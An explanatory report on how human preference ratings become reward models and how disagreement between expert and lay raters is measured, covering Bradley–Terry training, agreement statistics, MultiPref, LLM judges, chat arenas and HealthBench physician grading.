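# Expert and Lay Rater Disagreement in Reward Modeling

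## How do human ratings become a reward model, and how is disagreement measured?

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers have people compare answers, then train the reward model to give higher scores to the ones people preferred. Those scores then guide further training of the language model. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the standard way to fit language models to what users want.

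Some datasets collect judgments from crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. Others use physicians, lawyers or other specialists, and a few use both. A physician may mark down a health answer that a patient finds clear and reassuring, and a second physician may disagree with the first. The answers a reward model scores highly depend on whose judgments it was trained on and how developers handled conflicts between them.

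### From two clicks to an updated language model

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two answers, and a rater picks the better answer or calls a tie. Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B vaguely mentions light and the atmosphere and concludes that it is basically physics. Suppose one rater clicks "A much better" and another clicks "A slightly better".

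The same raters will seem to disagree more often if their rating scale has no option for a tie. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models, which had no tie and so made raters favor one answer. A rater who sees no difference between two answers records a tie on the five-point scale but chooses almost at random on the eight-point scale.

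Most developers then drop the strength of the preference, so "much better" and "slightly better" produce the same record, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For Llama 2, Meta used the strength by adding a margin to the training formula so that strong preferences produced larger score gaps. It removed the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

When several people have rated the same pair, the usual next step is a majority vote, as *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes. The winning label, called the majority label, stands for all the votes. Our two raters agreed, so the vote is easy. If the second rater had clicked B, put off by the technical term, there would be no majority, and somebody would have to choose a rule: call it a tie, ask a third person, or discard the pair.

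Experts often disagree with each other. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 preference pairs, two crowdworkers and two experts rated every pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts differed on 50.1% of pairs. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines the "expert majority" for about half of the dataset.

Next comes the reward model itself. Developers usually take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs one number, the reward score $r$, for a prompt and an answer. To connect scores with votes they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

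$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a four-point lead raises it to 0.98. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability.

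Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the label that people actually chose. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

At the start, both sky answers have the same score and the loss is 0.69. The training step raises A's score and lowers B's. The size of the adjustment is $1-\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, which shrinks as the gap widens, from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 once A leads by one point and 0.02 once A leads by four. It never reaches zero, so training on a pair labeled "A chosen" always moves the two scores a little further apart.

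### Why a 60/40 split and a unanimous vote look the same

That loss does not record how many raters preferred A. If five raters judge each of two pairs, all five might prefer A in the first pair and only three in the second. After a majority vote, both pairs are labeled "A chosen, B rejected", so the loss pushes the scores apart equally for both.

The loss of information comes from the vote and could be avoided. If developers keep every vote as its own training example, the average loss on the split pair is

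$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\,\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \Delta = r_A - r_B$$

which is smallest where $\sigma(\Delta)=0.6$, that is, at a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. Beyond that point the two dissenting votes push back. *Soft labels*, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts with the "hard" labels of a majority vote, work in the same way: the training target is the distribution of votes.

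| Votes for A and B | Majority label | Best score gap with the majority label | Best score gap with all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | A | no limit | no limit |
| 4 and 1 | A | no limit | 1.39 |
| 3 and 2 | A | no limit | 0.41 |

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref using either majority labels or all individual votes. On pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave that choice an average probability of 0.79, and the model trained on all votes gave it 0.67. Training on all votes made the scores less extreme, as expected from the arithmetic, but it did not make the model good at recognising contested pairs, which it still scored about as decisively as the agreed ones.

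In many preference datasets, only one person rates each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) imitates this by drawing one of MultiPref's four judgments per pair at random. Over many similar pairs on which 60% of people prefer A, single votes split roughly 60/40, so the training data fully preserves the disagreement. Majority votes over five raters would split about 68/32, which hides a little of it. But with one vote per pair, nobody can measure the disagreement. Jha wanted to compare rater pools in PRISM, another public dataset, but could not because no two people in it rated the same item.

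In the last stage the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective, in Lambert's notation, is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer. The second term penalizes $\pi$ for diverging from a reference model, usually the language model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

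The penalty also determines how strongly the trained model favors an answer that raters only narrowly preferred. At the mathematical optimum of this objective, the odds of writing A instead of B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. If raters split 60/40 in favor of A, a reward model that reflects the split accurately has a score gap of about 0.41. If the reference model was equally likely to write either answer, the trained model writes A 60% of the time with $\beta=1$, but with $\beta=0.1$ the odds become about 58 to 1. So even when the reward model represents a split vote accurately, the language model can end up writing the majority's answer almost every time. Training the reward model on majority labels makes the score gap larger.

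This pipeline assumes that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*. They consider that reasonable when raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views, and have an interface that captures those views without distortion. Experts and lay raters may well not share an understanding of the criterion. Finding out requires knowing who the raters are and comparing the right people with one another.

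### Three comparisons

A domain expert is a rater with training in the subject of the question, such as a physician rating an answer about drug doses. A lay rater has no such training, and may be a crowdworker, a patient or an ordinary user. Whether a rater is an expert depends on the question, so a cardiologist is a lay rater of an answer about tenancy law.

Studies define expertise differently. *ResponseRank* describes MultiPref's experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain, while Zhang and colleagues mention only that the dataset's creators asked about bachelor's and graduate degrees to determine expertise. Either test is looser than requiring a medical licence. Some raters are neither clearly expert nor clearly lay. For example, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, recruited 33 people from a graduate computer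 science course to judge general chat answers.

A claim that experts and lay people disagree can rest on any of three comparisons. Agreement between experts shows how far the profession shares a standard for the task, and agreement between lay raters shows the same for the public, or for whichever crowd the study hired. People usually quote the agreement between an expert and a lay rater, which means little without the other two figures. If experts agree with each other on 70% of pairs, lay raters agree with each other on 70%, and an expert and a lay rater agree on 69%, the groups are practically indistinguishable and the disagreement lies within them. If the figures are 85%, 85% and 65%, each group has a shared standard, but the two standards differ.

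The same caution applies to comparisons between whole groups. A winner reversal is a preference pair on which two rater pools choose opposite winners, excluding ties. Suppose 60% of experts and 60% of lay people prefer A. A majority of three randomly chosen raters from either group will choose A with probability 0.65, so a trio of experts and a trio of lay raters will choose opposite winners 46% of the time, even though the two groups have the same preferences. If 95% of each group prefers A, the figure drops to about 1%. A count of reversals therefore mixes real group differences with sampling chance on close pairs, and researchers need to know how often two halves of the *same* group would reverse each other.

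Published figures often combine these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report one chance-corrected agreement score for MultiPref, 0.268, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, without splitting the raters by pool. Each item has two expert and two crowdworker raters, so four of the six pairs match an expert with a crowdworker. The earlier MultiPref paper assumed no variability within each group, but the 50.1% split between experts rules that out.

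### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with the same label}}{\text{all items}}$$

The agreement rate depends on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters chose the same option (A, B or no preference) on 59% of pairs. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either answer, agreement rises to 81%.

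A deeper problem is that two people clicking at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes how often each rater uses each label, works out how often they would coincide if their choices were unrelated, and asks how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad p_e=\sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

The term $p_{1c}$ is the share of items that rater 1 labels $c$, and $p_{2c}$ is the same share for rater 2. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

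Say two raters agree on 74% of items. If each picks answer A half the time, chance agreement is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.50$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.74-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.48$$

If each picks A 80% of the time, chance agreement is $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.74-0.68}{1-0.68} \approx 0.19$$

Raw agreement is 74% for both pairs of raters, but kappa is less than half as high for the lopsided pair. Out of 100 items, the evenly balanced raters both pick A on 37 and both pick B on 37. Each of them picks B 50 times, so the other agrees on 37 of those 50. The lopsided raters both pick A on 67 items and both pick B on only 7, so nearly all their agreement is on A. Each of them picks B 20 times, and the other would agree on 4 of those by chance alone. Real preference data can also be lopsided. Jha found that MultiPref favors answer B by 1.78 to 1. With that tilt, and leaving ties aside, 74% raw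 agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.44.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal annotation, two annotators rated almost every item 4 or 5 on several quality scales. Chance agreement was so close to observed agreement that small fluctuations could change kappa widely, even pushing it below zero. The same study found a weighted kappa of 0.91 on a count that was well spread across its range. A low kappa can mean that raters have different standards, or only that the sample contained few bad answers.

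Plain kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad, which suits unordered labels but ignores how far apart two scores are. Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the distance between the scores, often squared. With squared distances, a 2 against a 5 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3.

Krippendorff's alpha takes the same idea further. It compares the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, $D_o$, with the average disagreement between any two ratings picked from the whole dataset, $D_e$:

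$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Researchers choose the distance to fit the data, using 0 or 1 for labels and the squared difference for scores. Alpha also works with any number of raters, while Cohen's kappa handles only two. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's to larger groups, but researchers do not typically use it for ordered categories. Dsouza and Kovatchev therefore switched to alpha when they merged their data and had four labels per item.

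### Scores, and the rater who is always stricter

For numerical scores, medical research in particular favours the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a model in which each score is a sum. Item $i$ gets from rater $j$ the score

$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + v_{ij}$$

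where $\mu$ is the overall average, $r_i$ is how much better or worse the item really is (not to be confused with the reward score), $c_j$ is the rater's constant bias, and $v_{ij}$ is everything else. Two versions of the ICC follow, which differ only in whether the variance of the bias, $\sigma_c^2$, counts against the raters:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2}$$

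The difference matters a great deal for experts, who may be harder to please. Suppose a lenient rater gives four answers the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a strict rater scores each answer one point lower, giving 1, 2, 3 and 4. The measures describe these two raters as follows.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement on exact scores | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa on exact scores, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.71 |
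| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| Raw agreement on the better answer, all six pairs | 100% |

The two raters never disagree about which answer is better, even though they never give the same score. The constant one-point difference between them cancels in a Bradley–Terry model, since $(r_A-1)-(r_B-1)=r_A-r_B$, so a reward model trained on the strict rater's comparisons would be identical to one trained on the lenient rater's. Absolute agreement matters when a score has to meet a fixed threshold. If a hospital accepted only answers that score 4 or more, the lenient rater would pass two of the four answers and the strict rater would pass one.

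A rater's strictness cancels only if the same person scores both answers. If a strict rater gives a good answer a 3 and a lenient rater gives a slightly worse one a 3, the scores don't show the real difference. The scale must also have enough room at the bottom. A strict rater cannot go below 1, so two poor answers that a lenient rater scores 1 and 2 may both get a 1. Finally, the strictness must lower both scores equally. An expert who takes off a point only for factual errors will reverse some preferences when only one answer contains an error. Strictness does not cancel in reward models that learn directly from 1-to-5 scores, an alternative to Bradley–Terry that Zhang and colleagues also tested.

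A rater's scores and direct comparisons can also disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters scored answers one at a time and, on a separate occasion, compared the same answers in pairs. The preference implied by a rater's two scores matched their direct choice on only 60% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.50. Constant strictness cannot explain the mismatch because it would affect both scores equally. Coarse scales that produce ties explain part of it, since counting "no preference" as compatible with a preference for either answer raises the match to 88%.

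One more distinction affects how reliable a study looks. An ICC can describe a single rater or the average of a panel, and averaging cancels some of the individual noise. If a single rater's ICC is $\rho$ and the raters have no constant biases, the average of $k$ raters has an ICC of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

so three raters with an individual value of 0.57 reach 0.80 together. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which collected human grades and picks to check the judgments of language models, shows how far apart the headline numbers from one set of raters can be. Alpha for a single rater's grade was 0.571, below the level that Krippendorff treats as reliable. The ICC for panel averages was 0.802, which a common convention calls good. Two raters picked the same winner in 72.1% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421. For a yes-or-no question on which raters answered yes only 11.8%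 of the time, kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that depends less on how rare an answer is, came to 0.846.

Verbal grades such as "moderate" or "good" are therefore unreliable for comparing studies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for an acceptable kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these measures, reports that medical research often requires an ICC above 0.75, and it warns against comparing scores across metrics. An ICC of 0.8 among physicians and a kappa of 0.4 among crowdworkers do not show that physicians agree twice as much. The physicians' ICC may describe the panel's average rating, and the crowdworkers may have judged pairs that were closer in quality.

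Developers who find substantial disagreement can handle it in three ways. They can treat it as noise and estimate one best label per pair, by majority vote or with a statistical model of each rater's reliability. They can train a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores for an answer instead of one number. Or they can train a group-specific reward model on judgments from only experts or only lay raters, and then decide whose scores should count for which questions.

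## How often do experts and crowdworkers prefer different chat answers?

MultiPref provides the best evidence on general chat because two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 preference pairs. On pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. It is hard to say how much of that comes from expertise, since the experts often disagreed with each other on other pairs.

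### What the raters did

Each pair consists of a prompt and answers from two of six language models. Raters judge one answer clearly or slightly better, or call a tie. *ResponseRank* reports that they also compare the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justify their choices. The pairs cover 5,323 distinct prompts, and about 26% of the judgments are ties.

Zhang and colleagues report 189 raters, all recruited through the online platform Prolific, while *ResponseRank* and *RE-PO* (2025) report 227. Either way, each person judged roughly 200 pairs, so a few unusual raters could affect a lot of the data. *RE-PO*, a training method that estimates each rater's reliability, estimated that most were reliable but discounted the votes of a sizeable minority. If one pool had more of these less reliable raters than the other, the resulting difference would look like an effect of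 expertise.

HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, is a useful comparison even though it has no expert pool. About 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned the scores into preferences, counting a one-point difference between two answers as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
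|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 2 crowdworkers, 2 experts | 3 to 5 crowdworkers |
| Source of the preference | direct comparison | difference between two scores |
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

A pair has diverging preferences if its raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them chose ties or slight preferences. HelpSteer2's lower rate may be partly due to its scoring method. A rater who gives both answers the same score has no recorded preference, even if they would have picked one in a direct comparison. But strong preferences in opposite directions are more common in HelpSteer2.

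A rate of 39% also sounds more dramatic than it is, because larger groups of raters are more likely to contain a disagreement. If each rater has an independent 10% chance of picking the less popular answer, two raters will disagree on 18% of answer pairs, but a group of four will contain a disagreement on 34%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the divergence to differences in taste and unclear prompts, and less of it to errors.

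Developers may never see the pairs that raters disagree on. Nvidia's original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to obtain the individual ratings to study them.

### Experts against crowdworkers on the same pairs

In August 2026, Jha separated the expert and crowdworker ratings that Zhang and colleagues had combined. Each pool had two raters, so it had a clear majority label only when both chose the same one. This happened in both pools on 2,885 pairs, or 27.6% of the dataset.

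The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, about 680 in all. On about 415 of them, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. On the remaining 265 or so, 9.2% of all the pairs, the two groups picked opposite winners.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of all pairs. If experts choose A, B and tie at the same rates as in the full dataset, two of them would agree by chance on about 36% of pairs, so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.21.

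To use the other 7,576 pairs, Jha needed a rule for pools whose members disagreed. The choice of rule changes the reversal rate by a factor of twelve:

| Rule for a split pool | Pairs counted | Labels differ | Winners reverse | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call it a tie | 10,461 | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose B if anyone did, then tie, then A | 10,461 | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
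| Choose A if anyone did, then tie, then B | 10,461 | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Choose A if anyone did, then B, then tie | 10,461 | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Drop the pair unless both pools are unanimous | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

Suppose one expert chooses A, while the other expert and both crowdworkers choose B. If a group is labeled A whenever any member chooses A, the experts' label is A and the crowdworkers' label is B, so the pair counts as a winner reversal even though three of the four people chose B. If a split group is labeled a tie instead, the pair doesn't count as a reversal.

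The 29.8% rule yields an especially high reversal rate because it never turns a split pool into a tie, so almost every pair has a winner from each pool, and the two can conflict. The gap between 9.4% and 16.8% comes from the dataset's tilt towards B. When a split pool can become B but never A, a reversal requires the other pool to be unanimous for A, which is rare. Allowing split pools to become A but never B produces more reversals, because unanimity for B is more common.

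### Is 9.2% a floor?

Jha calls 9.2% a floor, arguing that the true rate must be higher because unanimous pairs are easier than the rest. But the 2.5% in the first row of the table counts the same reversals. If a split pool counts as a tie, two pools can have opposite winners only when both are unanimous, so the same 265 or so pairs are divided by 10,461 instead of 2,885. The lower figure is the better choice if a pool that disagrees internally has no winner to reverse.

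Chance could also account for much of the 9.2%, because small panels often choose opposite answers on close pairs. When 60% of each group prefers the same answer, both two-person pools will be unanimous 27% of the time, and in 43% of those cases they will choose opposite answers. If a little over a fifth of the 2,885 pairs were this close and everyone agreed on the rest, the reversal rate would be about 9.2% even with no difference between the groups.

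Jha argues that the divergence is not concentrated on hard cases. When pairs were sorted into thirds by the quality gap between the two models, the share with differing labels was nearly the same in each third (48.1%, 50.3% and 51.4%). But that gap reflects the models' general performance, and a strong model can write a poor answer. The three figures are also far above 23.6%, so they include pairs on which a rater pool was split and depend on how ties are handled.

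A better test would check whether the pools differ more than they would if raters were assigned to them at random. Four raters can be divided into two pools of two in three ways. If two raters chose A and two chose B, only one of those ways puts both A voters in the same pool. So if expertise made no difference, there should be about two answer pairs on which both pools split between A and B for every one on which the pools chose opposite answers. If opposite choices were more common than that, the pools would really differ. Jha doesn't report this or any other comparison with randomly assigned pools.

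Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, offers a rough substitute. It has 80 multi-turn questions, and its human judgments include votes from the benchmark's authors and from recruited experts, so neither group is lay. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%, or about 21 comparisons. These two groups of specialists reversed each other almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did (9.2%). The questions and models were different and the sample was small, but the similarity is what one would expect if much of MultiPref's reversal rate came from small panels judging close pairs.

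The reversal rate that larger panels would produce could be higher or lower than 9.2%.

### Do crowdworkers agree with each other?

None of the MultiPref studies discussed here reports how often the two crowdworkers rating each comparison disagreed. Jha gives the disagreement rate only for experts, and Zhang and colleagues combine experts and crowdworkers. But Jha's published totals narrow the range of possible rates for crowdworkers.

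If a split pool counts as a tie, the two pools' labels differ on about 4,310 pairs. Both pools were unanimous on about 680 of these. On the other 3,630, one pool must have been split while the other unanimously chose a winner. The experts were unanimous on 49.9% of all pairs and both pools were unanimous on 27.6%, so only the experts were unanimous on at most 22.3%, or about 2,335 pairs. That leaves at least 1,295 pairs on which only the crowdworkers were unanimous. Together with the 2,885 pairs on which both pools were unanimous, this means the crowdworkers were unanimous on at least 40% of the dataset.

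The upper limit depends on an assumption. If agreement in one pool were unrelated to agreement in the other, the crowdworkers would have agreed on about 55% of pairs, since 27.6% is about 55% of 49.9%. More likely, pairs that are easy for experts are also easy for crowdworkers, which would put the figure below 55%.

Two crowdworkers therefore disagreed on between 45% and 60% of pairs. The experts' 50.1% is within that range, so these totals do not show that either pool was more consistent.

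### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six models twice, once from the experts' labels and once from the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical, even under the rule that gave the two groups opposite winners on 29.8% of pairs.

Most of the reversals canceled out, so switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by only −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the six models appear equally often, each is in about 3,490 pairs, and about 1,040 of those reverse. A model that loses 520 wins and gains 520 keeps the same win rate.

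Two neighboring models trade places only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it follows a normal distribution, the chance of a swap across a gap of $g$ points is

$$P(\text{swap}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2.6}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gaps between the six models, from top to bottom, were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The first was far too wide to cross. The models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping and did not.

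Jha then asked what would happen if more models occupied the same 20-point range at even intervals. With $K$ models there are $K-1$ gaps, and the chance that at least one pair swaps is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2.6}\right)^{K-1}$$

With six models, the gaps are 4.0 points wide and the chance is 0.28. With ten, the gaps shrink to 2.2 points and the chance rises to 0.86. With twenty, the chance is above 0.999.

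The estimate of 0.86 for ten models is weakly supported, because the formula behind it fails on the only ranking against which Jha could check it. Jha trusts the formula because it agrees with a separate check, in which resampling the real pairs and rebuilding both rankings displaced at least one of six models 28% of the time. But the formula gives 0.28 only if the six models are evenly spaced, and they were not. With the real gaps, it gives about 0.6, more than double the resampling result. It is still plausible that adding models makes displacement more likely, since packing more models into the same range leaves smaller gaps.

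Rankings can be fragile even when the voters stay the same. Huang and colleagues measured how few votes they would need to remove to change the top model, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile new study warns*. Removing 9 of 49,938 votes was enough in a version of Chatbot Arena judged by language models, while MT-Bench required 92 of 3,355. The researchers attribute MT-Bench's greater stability to its carefully written questions and expert raters, although a wide gap between its top two models would also make the top spot harder to change.

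Reward models learn from labels for individual pairs, not from win rates, so disagreements between the pools could affect them even when the ranking is stable. Jha expects the pools' differences to carry over into reward models but did not train any.

### LLM judges agree more with the crowd

Jha tested LLM judges, which are language models that developers use in place of human raters. Three openly available models each judged a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs on the same five-point scale the human raters used. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. The agreement figures below cover only pairs on which a judge was consistent across both orders.

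| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference, in points | Pairs on which the judge's preference reversed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 | 23.7% |

All three agreed more with the crowd, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. The evidence is weaker under the primary method Jha chose in advance, which uses every pair. With that method, the differences are 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three intervals reach zero.

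More consistent judges leaned less towards the crowd than less consistent ones did, so Jha withdrew an initial explanation that inconsistent judging was hiding some of the effect. The judges may instead have learned crowdworkers' tastes from their training data, but Jha did not know where that data came from and could not test the idea.

Technical choices mattered more than the choice of rater pool. When Jha changed only the output format, from a structured record to a single digit, one judge gave the same label as before on 47.2% of 500 pairs. A developer who reports that a judge agrees with humans 54% of the time should therefore state the output format and who the humans were.

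LLM judges sometimes disagree with lay people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. The students favored that model's story in 58% of their judgments on specific qualities such as empathy, while a panel of LLM judges favored it in 89%. When both stories came from DeepSeek models, the students leaned towards the older model's story, but the judges' overall scores were higher for the reasoning model's story in 19 of 20 pairs.

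The students barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070. Earlier readers reached about 0.72 using the same rubric on stories that differed much more in quality. Low agreement on MultiPref could likewise be due as much to answers being similar in quality as to the people judging them.

### Experts and ordinary voters in public arenas

Chat arenas collect far more votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo scores, which work like chess ratings.

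In November 2025, the largest of these sites launched a separate ranking based on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking for 139 models, using data from December 1, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 in the general ranking and 1545 in the expert one, while Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and 1440. On the usual Elo scale, Opus has about an even chance of beating Grok in the general ranking and about a 65% chance in the expert one.

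LMArena, now called Arena, attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. But the site defines its Expert Leaderboard by who wrote the prompts, so the prompts changed along with the voters. Harder questions could produce the same shift even if experts and other voters had the same taste. Models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points in the expert ranking, while the others lost 9. Prompt difficulty may explain this. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that, in the company's own arena, Claude models with extended reasoning beat the versions without it on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easy ones.

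Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, came closer to separating the effect of the voter from the effect of the prompt. They took 108,176 prompts from head-to-head comparisons in Scale's arena and sorted the users into 12 professions by their most recent job title. They tested whether knowing a voter's profession helps predict the vote. If profession made no difference, their test statistic would be around 209. It was 393, and 305 after they accounted for the topic of the prompt.

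That is strong evidence that professions differ, but the test does not measure by how much, and a sample this large can detect small differences. Controlling for topic also does not fully control for difficulty. Gu and colleagues found that 51% of legal professionals' questions about law and 61% of medical professionals' questions about medicine were highly difficult, much higher shares than among other users. A lawyer and a tenant may both ask about leases, but the lawyer's question is likely to be harder.

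In 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, software engineers gave all four Claude 4.5 models higher scores than people in other jobs did. Here too, each group voted on its own prompts.

Arena voters are not necessarily lay people either. Of the users in Scale AI's technical report, 88.6% had a college degree and 56.6% had an advanced or professional degree. Many of them would count as experts under MultiPref's criterion if the prompt fell within their field. Their votes still varied with presentation. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer (a token is a word or part of one) won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time.

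Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells human annotation, argues that LMArena voters reward formatting and confidence over accuracy. Its staff reviewed 500 leaderboard votes and disagreed with 52% of them. This disagreement cannot show that the voters were wrong, because pairs of MultiPref experts disagree almost as often.

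## How far do clinicians agree about AI answers to medical questions?

In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, two physicians who graded the same AI answer on the same point agreed a little over three quarters of the time. This figure overstates how consistent their judgments were, because they approved most of what they read and would often have agreed by chance. Other studies report anything from very low agreement among three psychiatrists to 95% among physicians scoring decisions about how to manage a patient. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers asked and how they counted agreement.

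In HealthBench, a physician reads a conversation and an AI answer, then marks whether the answer meets one criterion. The 34 criteria cover matters such as emergency referrals, hedging and asking the user for missing details. The dataset holds 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, answer and criterion. Of these cases, 94.1% have exactly two graders.

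Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met in 77% of their judgments. Two physicians who said "met" 77% of the time at random would agree on $0.77^2+0.23^2=64.6\%$ of cases, so

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.775-0.646}{1-0.646} \approx 0.36$$

This slightly understates agreement, because a case with three or more graders counts as a disagreement even if only one dissents. Counting pairs of graders instead gives a disagreement rate of about 22.0% and a kappa of 0.38. The chance-corrected figure is therefore about 0.37.

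### What lies behind the HealthBench disagreements

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model in which each label depends on the physician's general leniency, how easy the criterion is to meet, and a remainder. Physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in labels, criteria for 15.8% and the remainder for 81.8%.

They interpret the remainder as noise, meaning physicians' individual reactions to particular cases plus day-to-day variation in each physician's judgment. That goes too far, because the model has no term for the case. If one answer plainly meets a criterion, another plainly fails it, and every physician agrees about both, the difference between the two answers still ends up in the remainder.

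The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of this part's size. A yes-or-no label with a 77% pass rate has a variance of $0.77\times0.23=0.177$. Half the disagreement rate, 0.1125, is the variance between physicians judging the same case, or about 64% of the total. The other 36% is common to physicians judging the same case. Criteria explain 15.8 points of that, leaving about 20 points that must come from real differences between cases.

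| Source of variance in HealthBench labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Some answers meet a criterion and others do not, and physicians agree which | about 20% |
| Some physicians are more lenient than others | 2.4% |
| A physician's judgment of one particular case | about 61% |

So about a quarter of the supposed noise reflects differences between the answers, and physicians agree on those differences. The last row is still by far the largest. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of it reflects settled opinions and how much would change on a second reading. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that much of it would change. They cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same atypical breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

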